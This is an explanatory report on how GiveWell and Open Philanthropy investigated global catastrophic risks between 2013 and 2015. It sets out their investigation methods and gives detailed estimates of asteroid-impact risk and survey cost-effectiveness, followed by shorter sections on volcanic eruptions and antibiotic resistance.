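# Open Philanthropy's investigations of global catastrophic risks, 2013 to 2015

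## How GiveWell and Good Ventures investigated catastrophic risks

Between 2013 and 2015, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures studied about a dozen possible global catastrophes, from asteroid impacts and nuclear war to engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They wanted to decide which ones a large donor should work on. The two organisations did this research together, first as GiveWell Labs and then as the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). By early 2016, Open Philanthropy had chosen AI and biosecurity (protecting people against pandemics and biological weapons) as focus areas.

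### From charities to causes

GiveWell announced Labs on 8 September 2011 and renamed it on 20 August 2014, according to the wiki entry *Open Philanthropy*. GiveWell had built its reputation on charities with measurable results, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. In its plans for 2014, GiveWell wrote that it wanted Labs to be bold instead, and that boldness would be incompatible with having "copious evidence" for every recommendation.

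In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky named catastrophic risks as one of four priorities for GiveWell Labs. He reasoned that nobody has a good incentive to prevent a disaster whose victims would be spread across the whole world, and that no interest group lobbies governments to prepare for one. Of the 82 foundations whose funding GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats. Climate change was moderately popular, but none of the foundations worked on any other catastrophic risk. Karnofsky's one stated worry was that a funder would find it extremely hard to tell whether a project had succeeded.

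By May 2013 the researchers had stopped looking for good charities or projects and were looking for good causes. *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* (GiveWell, 2013) defined a cause as a set of problems or opportunities where the people involved tend to deal with one another and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. Malaria is an example, because someone who knows the field can judge each new malaria project more easily. GiveWell had found that its opinion of a project in an unfamiliar field swung with every new piece of information. It had also come to think that a field might be worth funding even if it had no projects ready for money, since projects often appear only after a funder commits to the field.

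In March 2014, GiveWell set itself a "stretch goal", one it might well miss, of making substantial commitments within the year to causes in two categories, US policy and global catastrophic risks (GiveWell 2014, *GiveWell Labs – progress in 2013 and plans for 2014*). A commitment would probably mean at least one staff member spending much of their time on the cause for several years, with $5 million to $30 million a year available to spend. GiveWell thought it could manage one to three causes in each category. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy reported that it had met the spirit of the goal about a month late, though with a longer list of causes and less money promised up front to any of them.

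### What counted as a global catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy used the term "global catastrophic risks" for risks so severe that they could change humanity's course for the worse over the very long term. The outcomes ranged from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. Some other writers apply the term to any disaster that kills a great many people, which would include the Second World War, while others reserve it for events that kill a large part of humanity. Open Philanthropy's definition depends on an event's long-run effects and sets no threshold for the number of deaths.

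Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, listed the possibilities that worried him most. He wrote the list partly as a check on his own optimism, since he believed that economic and technological progress does far more good than harm and saw catastrophes as the most serious counterargument. There were seven:

- More powerful technology, particularly nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI, could make wars, terrorist acts and accidents more dangerous.
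- A natural pandemic could do unprecedented damage, perhaps helped by resistance to antibiotics.
- Climate change could lead to a major humanitarian crisis or to consequences that nobody anticipates.
- Innovation could slow down or stop, and a long stagnation could cause problems of its own.
- A shortage of one resource, such as oil, food or water, could hold back the world economy.
- An asteroid, a supervolcano or a solar flare could strike.
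- An oppressive government could gain power over a substantial part of the world.

Karnofsky thought complete extinction from any of these was quite unlikely within a century or so. A disease would need a historically unusual combination of deadliness and contagiousness, and even then some people would survive in government refuges or remote places. A year later, none of GiveWell's published or ongoing investigations covered stagnation, resource shortages or oppressive government.

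### Importance, crowdedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy compared causes by three criteria. Importance is how much harm a problem does or could do. Crowdedness is how much attention and money it already gets, and funders prefer less crowded causes. Tractability is the extent to which more money or work could reduce the problem. In 2014, Alexander Berger, the GiveWell analyst who had led most of the investigations, applied all three criteria to catastrophic risks as a class in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*.

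He expected the class to do well on importance, either because new technologies might make a disaster much more likely or because of the value of all the people who would live later if no disaster happened. The size of the disasters was not enough to make the case, since natural catastrophes are so rare that they cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of expected deaths a year.

Global catastrophic risks looked even better on crowdedness. Insurers and governments pay little attention to events they think very improbable, and the future generations who would gain most from prevention cannot vote. Berger's impression was that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk on which they spent more than single-digit millions. He inferred that a newcomer might find easy and valuable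 work still undone, but he did not treat the neglect as proof, because people also neglect problems they can do nothing useful about.

The third criterion concerns that possibility, and Berger expected this class of risks to do badly on it. Humanity has almost no practice with such events, it may have to get the response right the first time, and a funder could work for decades without learning whether the risk had gone down. He tentatively concluded that the first two criteria outweighed the third. He did not use a formula to reach this conclusion. GiveWell had said from the start that it would rely on judgement calls and did not intend to wait for an explicit framework.

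### How a shallow investigation worked

A shallow investigation was a brief look at a cause, which GiveWell used to decide what to study further. GiveWell chose causes partly for how easy they were to study, not only for how promising they seemed. In its September *GiveWell Labs update*, GiveWell (2013) described much of its aim at that stage as "learning how to learn", so it favoured subjects that it had the knowledge and staff to investigate. When a reader asked that December why AI was missing, Karnofsky answered that GiveWell planned to look into it fairly soon and that priorities depended partly on how easy a cause was to learn about. Chance also played a part. Notes of a GiveWell staff meeting show that Ben Rachbach did preliminary research on supervolcanoes as trial work when he was a job candidate.

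Staff next limited the time for each investigation, usually to about 20 hours, although climate change took much longer because the literature is so large. At GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013) on 30 May, they discussed a "super shallow" version with 10 to 12 hours of work and two conversations. Some worried that so little work could make them more confident in decisions that were still arbitrary. Their remedy was to choose the right experts to talk to, which they agreed was the most important decision in the process.

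The conversations supplied most of the content. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (jefftk, 2013) transcribes an August 2013 telephone call in which Karnofsky said that the analyst would pick two or three people who knew the field, ask them what the problem was, what could be done and who was doing it, and read whatever they sent. The aim was to collect the field's conventional wisdom. GiveWell published notes of many of these conversations. In *A conversation with Sean Brocklebank on April 18, 2013* (GiveWell, 2013), from the volcano investigation, Brocklebank, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, talked with Rachbach and Berger about damage to the food supply and whether a global system for detecting eruptions early would be worth its cost.

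The last step was the write-up, which had the same form for every cause. It opened with short answers to three questions: what the problem is, what a funder could do about it, and who already works on it. It then gave fuller answers and listed the open questions, the people the analyst had spoken to, and the sources, so readers could see how thin the research behind it was. Karnofsky compared the gain in knowledge to the difference between having read one magazine article about a subject and having talked to a couple of experts.

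### What a medium investigation added

For a medium investigation, staff put the same questions to more people. Karnofsky described around 30 conversations over some months, compared with two or three for a shallow investigation. The extra conversations were meant to reduce the risk of relying too heavily on a few experts with unusual opinions.

The first medium investigation of a catastrophic risk was about geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. GiveWell's *Geoengineering research* reports that the extra work made GiveWell more confident that few people funded the field. GiveWell also learned that a new funder would have to build the field up, because few organisations were ready to expand, and that some of the best-informed people were not sure they wanted a new funder. It could easily have missed these doubts if it had held only two or three conversations. But it could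 not yet identify or assess any particular grant.

GiveWell stopped there because, in all its investigations, it tried to pause once a significantly better understanding would take far more effort than the work already done. Here a better understanding meant mastering the science or the politics, which could take years, and a few more conversations would have added little. The next step was to find a specialist. *Deep Investigations of New Causes* (Karnofsky, 2013) proposed looking for one through consulting work and exploratory grants of around $100,000 each, without much vetting. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, which Karnofsky estimated was a fraction of one per cent of what Good Ventures would give away over its lifetime. Staff time was much scarcer than money, which largely explains why the investigations were so short.

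### The general overview of February 2014

In February 2014, GiveWell (2014) published a shallow overview of organisations and measures that address catastrophic risks as a whole. Analysts had spoken to two people, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and had read some documents. GiveWell called the investigation "rather cursory".

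GiveWell learned almost nothing about how large the total risk was. Baum knew of no credible estimate of the total probability of a global catastrophe over the next decade or two. The astronomer Martin Rees had given humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century, but Baum considered that number sensitive to many poorly understood details. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, had assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, or roughly a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. Shulman expected a civilisation descended from ours to exist in a million years. That would be practically impossible under the Stern Review's constant annual risk, so his expectation depends on the risk falling over time. He gave reasons it might: fewer technological surprises as technology matures, a long decline in violence, and eventually settlements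 in space. He also warned that people who think the risks are large are more likely to publish estimates of them. GiveWell guessed, "with very limited confidence", that new technologies posed significantly larger risks than nature did.

GiveWell was clearer about who was working in the area, and listed seven organisations. The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1.1 million. The Skoll Global Threats Fund gave away more, roughly $10 million in 2011, but mostly for climate change. Baum suggested several ways to reduce the risks, including larger grain stores, bunkers and better relations between nations, but GiveWell said it had no good sense of which general measures would work best. Both interviewees worked for organisations on the list, so they knew the field well but may have been less willing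 to tell a funder that it did not need money.

### Why future generations matter

How important any of this is depends heavily on a moral question, and GiveWell set out the main positions in the same overview. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last one per cent would also prevent nearly all of human history.

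Some philosophers disagree with Parfit and deny that it is bad if future people never come to exist. Some economists, including William Nordhaus, object that placing a high value on future generations would also require people alive today to save and invest far more than they would accept. A donor persuaded by these objections would have little reason to pay for protection against very rare natural disasters, but could still worry about a likelier danger from new technology. A donor who agrees with Parfit might value even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction more than almost anything else.

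GiveWell began its investigations before deciding how much ethical weight to give the far future. On a call in August 2013, other participants urged Karnofsky to study long-run effects earlier in the process. He agreed that the questions were very important but doubted that anyone could answer them firmly enough to rule out a cause, whereas GiveWell could find out in a few hours who was already funding it. Six months later, GiveWell still listed the ethical weight of the far future among its open questions.

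A related disagreement was about which disasters should most worry people who care about the long-term future. Some people at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, so extinction was nearly all that mattered. Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, argued against this from their own moral premise in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). He thought that almost every risk, with AI as a possible exception, was much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. If civilisation has even a modest chance of never fully recovering from the smaller disasters, the two kinds of event threaten the long-term future about equally. To use invented numbers, if the probability over the next century is 1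 in 100 for a disaster that kills hundreds of millions and 1 in 10,000 for extinction, then a 1 per cent chance of failing to recover from the former makes the danger from each 1 in 10,000.

The argument depends on that chance of failing to recover, which Beckstead had no way to measure. He pointed out that the influenza pandemic of 1918 and the two world wars each killed at most about 5 per cent of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries and so could not have interrupted it. Historians also disagree about what caused that progress. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, told him that it needed a particular scientific culture that arose in Europe, while the historian David Christian thought some form of industrialisation was practically inevitable. This is good evidence against being confident of recovery,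 but it gives no figure for the odds, and Beckstead himself guessed that recovery was significantly more likely than not. He added that Open Philanthropy might change its approach substantially if it changed its mind on this point. Under its approach at the time, a pandemic or a nuclear war could be a candidate without threatening extinction.

### Dates of the investigations

- 12 March 2013: asteroids, in Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013).
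- By 30 May 2013: climate change.
- June 2013: volcanoes, in Coefficient Giving's *Large Volcanic Eruptions* (2013).
- July 2013: nuclear war, in GiveWell's *Nuclear security* (2013).
- October 2013: geoengineering research, at medium depth.
- February 2014: catastrophic risks in general.
- By the time of Berger's post in 2014: antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms. GiveWell had also commissioned a study of disaster shelters from Beckstead.
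- After Berger's post: AI and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, both of which GiveWell lists among its shallow investigations.
- September 2015: nuclear war again and more fully, in GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015).
- October 2015: the governance of solar geoengineering, according to Open Philanthropy's *Research Reports*.

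## Asteroid impacts and the low rate of natural catastrophes

GiveWell's researchers started with asteroids partly because they are much easier to measure than the other risks. Astronomers can estimate how many large ones come near the Earth, count how many they have already found, and calculate how often one should hit. Open Philanthropy (2013), a shallow investigation published in March of that year, found that little of the danger remained because NASA had already located most of the asteroids that could do worldwide damage.

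NASA believed it had found every near-Earth asteroid at least about 10 kilometres wide, the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. Asteroids wider than 1 kilometre might also affect the whole world. By September 2011 NASA had found 911 of an estimated 981 of these, or 93 per cent, and none of the 911 will threaten the Earth in the next few centuries. Astronomers estimated the total by scaling up from a sample of near-Earth asteroids observed by the WISE space telescope. Open Philanthropy did not check these claims independently but thought they were probably robust.

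The harm an impact would do is much less certain. The only impact in recorded history known to have caused serious damage flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest near the Tunguska river in 1908. Estimates of the harm from larger impacts rest on models.

### How a survey lowers the risk

A survey of asteroids can lower the estimated risk of an impact without changing any asteroid's orbit. An asteroid's current orbit almost completely determines whether it will hit the Earth this century, so the probability of an impact reflects what astronomers do not know. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which has no effect on the cars but lets the pedestrian learn whether it is safe to cross.

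On average, each near-Earth object has a chance of about 1.6 in a billion of hitting the Earth in any given year. The committee estimated that about 940 of them were wider than 1 kilometre, which implies one impact by an object of that size roughly every 665,000 years, close to the committee's own figure of 700,000. Until astronomers find an object and calculate its orbit, it counts towards the assessed risk at this average rate. Once they do, it almost always turns out to be harmless, and the assessed risk falls by its share. If it were heading for the Earth, the assessed risk would rise sharply, but people would have time to deflect it or prepare.

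Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute used these probabilities to calculate the expected number of deaths a year from asteroid impacts. For each size of asteroid, he multiplied the deaths from one impact by the yearly chance of an impact, and added up the results. He assumed that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide would kill a tenth of the world's population and that one 10 kilometres wide would kill everyone. Before the survey, the total was more than 1,000 deaths a year, mostly from the largest asteroids. Once astronomers had found 85 per cent of the asteroids wider than 1 kilometre, the total fell to 91. Undiscovered large asteroids accounted for about half of the 91, and smaller asteroids for the rest.

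The average of 91 deaths a year from asteroids comes from extremely rare years with an enormous number of deaths, and nearly every other year has none. The committee compared this average with 36,000 deaths a year from earthquakes and 1 million from malaria.

Mark Boslough, a physicist who served on one of the committee's panels, thought that even 91 deaths was too high an estimate. In *Minority Opinion* (2010), he argued that the best estimate of the size needed for a global catastrophe was 3 kilometres, not 1.5. An asteroid twice as wide carries eight times the energy. According to Harris, astronomers had already found every near-Earth object above 3 kilometres except for comets with very long orbits. On this view, the chance of a global catastrophe from an asteroid this century was about zero, and the estimate of 91 deaths would fall by roughly half. With the 1.5-kilometre threshold, Boslough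 put the chance at 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000. The thresholds differ because a large impact would kill most of its victims by changing the climate, and views differ on how much disruption the climate and the food supply could stand.

### The remaining chance of a global catastrophe

In 2014 Berger combined the committee's impact rate with NASA's progress to estimate the risk that was left. The committee expected a "possible global catastrophe", an impact by an asteroid about 1 kilometre wide, once every 700,000 years. Over a century, with 7 per cent of these asteroids still untracked, the chance is:

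1/700,000 × 100 × 0.07 = 1/100,000

A calculation based on the number of undiscovered asteroids gives nearly the same answer. If 70 remain undiscovered and each has a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting Earth each year, the chance of an impact over a century is about 1 in 90,000. Without any survey, it would have been 1 in 7,000. Berger added that the true figure was probably lower than 1 in 100,000, and one reason to agree is that astronomers will keep finding these asteroids during the century.

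The calculation assumes that untracked asteroids are as likely to hit the Earth as tracked ones. This may be wrong, because the last few found will tend to have unusual orbits, and the National Research Council warned that its models were much less reliable for those. The estimate also depends on there being 981 large asteroids in total. If there were 1,050, twice as many would be untracked and the risk would double.

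Open Philanthropy left out comets because NASA's scientists had estimated that they posed about 1 per cent of the threat that asteroids posed before the survey. Astronomers have since removed more than nine-tenths of the asteroid risk and hardly any of the comet risk, so comets now make up a larger part of what remains. Berger cited an estimate by the scientist Vaclav Smil that the chance of a catastrophic encounter with a comet was probably below 0.001 per cent over 50 years, which could make the two dangers about equal. The same NASA scientists thought that comets might have caused most of the impacts large enough for mass extinctions. Comets would therefore matter most to a donor who worries mainly about extinction, but astronomers might have only months or a few years of warning of one, and no proposed survey could list them all.

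### What it costs to avoid a death

By 2012 Harris had lowered his estimate to 64 deaths a year. In a conference talk reported by Lakdawalla (2012) in *DPS 2012*, he asked whether it was worth paying to lower it further. He expected that another 16 years of surveys, at a cost of about $1 billion, would find 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than 140 metres and reduce the figure to 33 deaths a year. The difference of 31 deaths a year comes to 496 over 16 years, at a cost of about $2 million per death avoided.

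The cost per death avoided depends heavily on the period over which the benefit is counted. Harris's figure is based on the full reduction from the survey's first day, although reaching it would take 16 years. If the reduction built up evenly, the survey would avoid only half as many deaths in that time, at a cost of $4 million each. But a list of asteroids stays useful after the survey ends. If it avoided 31 deaths a year for a century, the cost would be about $320,000 each.

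Harris also treated every discovery as the end of the danger from that asteroid. Steve Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected at the same meeting that astronomers can usually show quickly that an asteroid will miss, but can rarely show that one will hit. His example was an asteroid called 2011 AG5, which then had a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2040. It would do so only if it first passed through a region of space 365 kilometres wide in 2023. A spacecraft that reached it before then would have to shift its path by at most 365 kilometres, whereas a later mission might have to shift it by the width of the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres. Governments might therefore have to pay for a mission before they knew that they needed one, and Harris's $1 billion did not cover any missions. (Later observations ruled out the impact.)

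Whether $2 million is a good price depends on who is paying. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Newberry (2021) noted that government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, while the best traditional charities can save one for about $3,500. By these standards, the survey was reasonable value for a government but very poor value for a donor who could fund bed nets instead. Harris thought the survey was expensive as insurance and that its real value was scientific.

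Not everyone accepts the average number of deaths as the right measure. The National Research Council also thought of the spending as an insurance premium, but it left the size of the premium to politicians, because an average of under 100 deaths a year is a poor guide to how bad a single impact could be. Martin Rees gave a newspaper a much larger figure for the premium, $1 billion a year. Boslough (2019) explained that Rees had assumed an impact every few million years that killed a billion people, valued each life at several million dollars and added ten years of world economic output for the recovery. Boslough replied that policymakers pay far less than several million dollars to prevent a death. The B612 Foundation, which campaigns for asteroid detection, objected in *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat* that people do not respond to disasters according to averages. This is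 also true of earthquakes and epidemics, so it gives a donor no particular reason to choose asteroids.

### What a donor could pay for

The most concrete option in 2013 was a space telescope called Sentinel. The B612 Foundation, led by the former astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart, wanted to raise $450 million to build it, launch it in 2018 and find 90 per cent of asteroids wider than 140 metres in six and a half years. No private group had ever launched a mission into deep space. According to *The Save-the-World Foundation*, an August 2013 article in *Science*, the telescope would cost about $250 million, and the launch, operations and staff would cost $200 million. Sentinel would detect asteroids by their heat from an orbit near that of Venus, looking outwards with the sun behind it.

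Experts disagreed about the design. Sending data from so far away is difficult, so Sentinel would transmit only the images in which something had moved. Amy Mainzer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued that this would miss many of the faintest asteroids, which are the ones still undiscovered. She wanted NASA to build a rival telescope, NEOCam, closer to the Earth. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object office at the laboratory, liked the plan but doubted that B612 could raise the money. The foundation wanted $20 million by the end of the year and at least $40 million a year for the next decade.

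Lu estimated a 30 per cent chance that Sentinel would find an asteroid that needed deflecting within the next century. This looks high compared with the National Research Council's figures, which imply about a 5 per cent chance per century of an impact by an asteroid 50 metres wide, and a 0.3 per cent chance for one 140 metres wide. Lu may have counted asteroids that would need a mission because nobody could rule out a collision. Either way, few of the asteroids would have been large enough to cause a global catastrophe.

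The alternative was to lobby a government to pay for a telescope. In 2005 Congress had told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. The National Research Council estimated that meeting that target even by 2030 would cost $50 million a year, and NASA was spending about $20 million. The $30 million annual shortfall from 2013 to 2030 comes to about $510 million, roughly the price of Sentinel. A successful lobbying campaign could therefore have achieved about as much for a small part of the cost. Open Philanthropy had no estimate of what a campaign would cost or how likely it was to succeed, and listed this among its open questions.

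Some evidence suggested that Congress would act without a donor's help. On 15 February 2013, a month before the investigation came out, a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured many people. On the same day, an asteroid 45 metres wide narrowly missed the Earth. Two Democrats on the House subcommittee on space called for more spending, and the Republican chairman of the science committee announced a hearing. Open Philanthropy concluded that asteroids were still on the agenda of both Congress and NASA. Berger later described the cause as more crowded than other natural risks, though apparently more tractable, and did not include it among the leading candidates. Government spending counted more heavily against asteroids than against biosecurity.

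### Why natural risks are probably small

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and there may be others that nobody has thought of, so Berger used a more general argument based on how long humans have survived. Our species is several hundred thousand years old. If it had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years, or 30 such periods, would have been 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. A risk that high, about 1 in 1,000 per century, is therefore unlikely, and anything much higher is hard to believe. The argument does not show that the real risk is as low as the estimates for asteroids.

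The fossil record of other species gives a lower estimate. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) starts from the five mass extinctions of the last 540 million years, each of which killed over three-quarters of species. That is roughly one every 100 million years, or a chance of about one in a million per century. Open Philanthropy called this estimate naive and said it could easily believe a figure 10 or even 100 times higher or lower. Most of these extinctions seem to have unfolded over geological periods. Humans might survive a slow change that killed many other species, but a much smaller disaster could still ruin a civilisation.

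The main objection to the survival argument, raised by Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, is that people will always find that their own planet has escaped destruction, however common destruction is. Even if some cosmic event sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, a few planets would by chance last long enough to produce observers, who would see a long record of safety.

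Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date the Earth formed instead of how long it has lasted. If sterilising events were common, planets that formed late would rarely survive long enough to have inhabitants, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such events hit a given planet less than about once in a billion years. But their limit covers only events that permanently destroy or sterilise a planet, not an eruption or a disease that kills every human and leaves other life alive, so it answers the objection for only some of the dangers Berger had in mind.

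Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated limits on the natural extinction risk from how long humans have survived. If the risk each year is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They took t to be 200,000 years, a cautious age for *Homo sapiens*. They concluded that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, since the chance of surviving that long at that rate is 10 per cent, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, since the chance would then be about one in a million. When they used the 2-million-year history of the genus *Homo*, the probable limit fell to 1 in 870,000 a year.

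They then tested how far the survivors' problem could distort these limits. Early humans needed time to develop language, writing and science before anyone could date a fossil or ask the question. In the simplest of their four models, this step happens by chance and is equally likely at any time. However slow they made it, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, because when extinction is very likely, the few species that develop science must do so unusually early. Suppose extinction usually comes after 1,000 years and science usually takes a million. The rare survivors would typically develop science after about 1,000 years, so their history would be much shorter than the at least 200,000 years that humans have behind them.

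Two other models, in which the step becomes more likely over time or happens in several stages, usually gave similar results. The exception is a model in which science always takes a fixed time. If it takes exactly 195,000 years, everyone who can ask the question has survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a fixed time implausible because chance affects almost every biological and cultural process. They are probably right, but their result depends on this assumption, since their other models approach the fixed-time model as early science becomes nearly impossible. Open Philanthropy helped to fund the work, as they acknowledged, but anyone can check the mathematics.

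The table converts the various estimates to chances per century.

| Event | Chance per century | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Impact by an asteroid about 1 km wide, ignoring surveys | 1 in 7,000 | National Research Council |
| The same, counting only untracked asteroids | 1 in 100,000 | Berger |
| Impact by an asteroid about 10 km wide, ignoring surveys | 1 in 1 million | National Research Council |
| Mass extinction from any natural cause | about 1 in 1 million | Open Philanthropy |
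| Human extinction from all natural causes, using *Homo sapiens* | probably below 1 in 870 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Human extinction from all natural causes, using the genus *Homo* | probably below 1 in 8,700 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |

The survival record is evidence about the risk of extinction, but Open Philanthropy's definition of a global catastrophe also included the end of industrial civilisation, and our ancestors had no industry to lose. A disaster that ruined harvests for several years might have left little trace among small bands of hunters but could kill billions of people today. Berger recognised part of this problem when he wrote that the modern world's dependence on particular infrastructure could make some natural risks partly unprecedented. If natural risk is low and the total risk this century is large, most of the total must come from dangers that earlier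 humans never faced, but a low natural risk does not by itself prove that the risk from new technology is high.

### What happened after 2013

Sentinel never flew. NASA ended its agreement to support the mission in 2015 after B612 missed its deadlines, and the foundation later gave up on the telescope. A grant of a few million dollars in 2013 would probably have achieved very little, as Yeomans's doubts about the fundraising suggested.

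In 2013 Open Philanthropy relied on advocates' claims that existing technology could move an asteroid. NASA tested this in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 32 minutes. The result supports the claims for small asteroids, but Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide, and an asteroid 1 kilometre wide has over 200 times its volume. In 2010 the National Research Council thought that nuclear explosions might work on objects up to a few kilometres wide and that there was no feasible defence against anything larger.

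The US government also took over the job B612 had wanted to do. NEOCam became NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA approved for construction in 2022 at a cost of about $1.2 billion. When NASA chose a rocket in February 2025, the earliest launch date was September 2027. This supports Open Philanthropy's judgement that the government would keep working on the problem, but the work has been slow. If Sentinel had launched on time and worked as planned, it would have finished its survey in early 2025, perhaps a decade before NEO Surveyor can. At Harris's figure of 31 deaths a year, having the results ten years earlier would have avoided about 310 expected deaths for $450 million, or about $1.5 million per death avoided.

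Of the later work, Newberry's estimate that detection had been highly cost-effective seems to disagree most with the 2013 verdict. He put the cost of all past surveys at $600 million and the chance of a catastrophic impact in a century, before any survey, at 1 in 5,000. He assumed that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that advance warning would give a 1 in 20 chance of preventing it. On these assumptions, the surveys saved 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each. The 1 in 20 was a placeholder. If the chance were 1 in 2, which DART makes a little easier to believe, saving each life would have cost about $3,200, slightly less than through the best charities.

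But those surveys had already removed most of the risk before Open Philanthropy looked into it. The relevant figure for a new donor is the cost of dealing with the remaining risk, which Newberry put at $75,000 per life saved. He divided an assumed cost of $1.2 billion by about 16,000 expected deaths, which treats finding the remaining asteroids as certain to prevent all of those deaths. He left out the 1 in 20 chance that he had used for the past surveys. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life saved, which is close to Harris's figure and more than 400 times Newberry's figure for the best charities.

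Newberry also considered a donor who counts everyone who might live in the future. He assumed that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and that about 100 trillion people could live if humanity stays on the Earth. On these assumptions, the past surveys cost about $18,000 per life saved, and finishing the work would cost just under $1,800 per life. The second figure again leaves out the 1 in 20, which raises it to about $36,000. If humanity spreads through the solar system, each dollar spent on the past surveys saved about 500 million future lives. Almost any reduction in the risk of extinction looks cheap on that assumption, so the assumption alone is not enough reason for a donor to choose asteroids over a larger risk.

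## Volcanoes, solar storms, drug resistance, nanotechnology and disaster shelters

Besides asteroids, Open Philanthropy looked at six subjects that did not become focus areas: volcanic eruptions, antibiotic resistance, geomagnetic storms, atomically precise manufacturing, disaster shelters and food security. Most of these investigations were brief, and a single consideration usually decided the outcome. The investigation of geomagnetic storms took much longer because sources differed so widely on the danger that Open Philanthropy hired someone to examine the evidence.

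### Volcanic eruptions

A very large eruption would do most of its damage through the food supply. Ash can bury farmland across millions of square kilometres, and the eruption also cools the atmosphere. Volcanologists rank eruptions on the volcanic explosivity index (VEI), a logarithmic scale. In June 2013 Coefficient Giving gave these frequencies for the largest sizes:

- VEI 7 or above: once every few hundred years. The most recent was Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which probably ruined crops as far away as New England the following summer.
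- VEI 8 or above: once every 30,000 years or so in published estimates, and once every 10,000 to 15,000 years in newer, unpublished work.
- VEI 9 or above: anywhere from once every 30,000 years to once every 30 million years.

Berger concluded that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures happen at most once every 10,000 years, which puts the chance of one this century below 1 per cent. A catastrophic eruption could be up to 1,000 times as likely as an impact by an untracked asteroid, or about 300 times as likely if such eruptions happen once every 30,000 years. Human extinction seemed improbable in either case. If VEI 9 eruptions are as common as the highest estimates imply, humans have already lived through several.

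The risk from volcanoes looked hard to reduce. Nobody can prevent an eruption, and the analysts knew of no technology that would soon change this. Eruptions were also hard to predict. The volcanologist Stephen Sparks told GiveWell that satellites can detect signs of unrest at a volcano, but scientists cannot be sure that it will erupt or how large the eruption would be. To judge the size, they would need to know how much magma the volcano holds, and their methods for imaging its interior were not good enough.

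Brocklebank, the economist GiveWell also interviewed, was more hopeful. He cited a 2012 article in *Nature* as evidence that the ground may deform years before a VEI 8 eruption. With a few years' warning, governments could store food, feed less of the harvest to livestock and plan what to grow in a world that might be 5 to 15°C colder for several years.

GiveWell did not know what such preparations would cost or achieve, and a year later Berger still listed the value of further research as an open question. Some of that research looked cheap. Sparks thought the Global Volcano Model, a project to collect better data on past eruptions, had probably cost about a million dollars. GiveWell knew of no major organisation trying to reduce the humanitarian risk. There is therefore a strong case that stopping eruptions is intractable, but a weaker case that preparing for them is.

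The size of the eruption also matters. In notes published by GiveWell (2013), Sparks singled out the smaller eruptions that disrupt the whole world every few hundred years. If one happens every 300 years on average, the chance of at least one in a century is about 28 per cent. But Tambora did not halt progress in the nineteenth century, so an eruption of that size would meet Open Philanthropy's definition of a global catastrophe only if the world is much more fragile now than it was then.

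The field has since gained the kind of organisation GiveWell could not find. In *Introducing: the Global Volcano Risk Alliance charity*, the volcanologist Lara Mani and a colleague announced what they described as the first charity to work on volcanic risk.

### Antibiotic resistance

Microbes are evolving resistance to antibiotics faster than companies develop new ones. Berger saw this as a growing threat to public health but not to civilisation, because people lived without antibiotics until about 1940. Most of the progress against infectious disease came before then.

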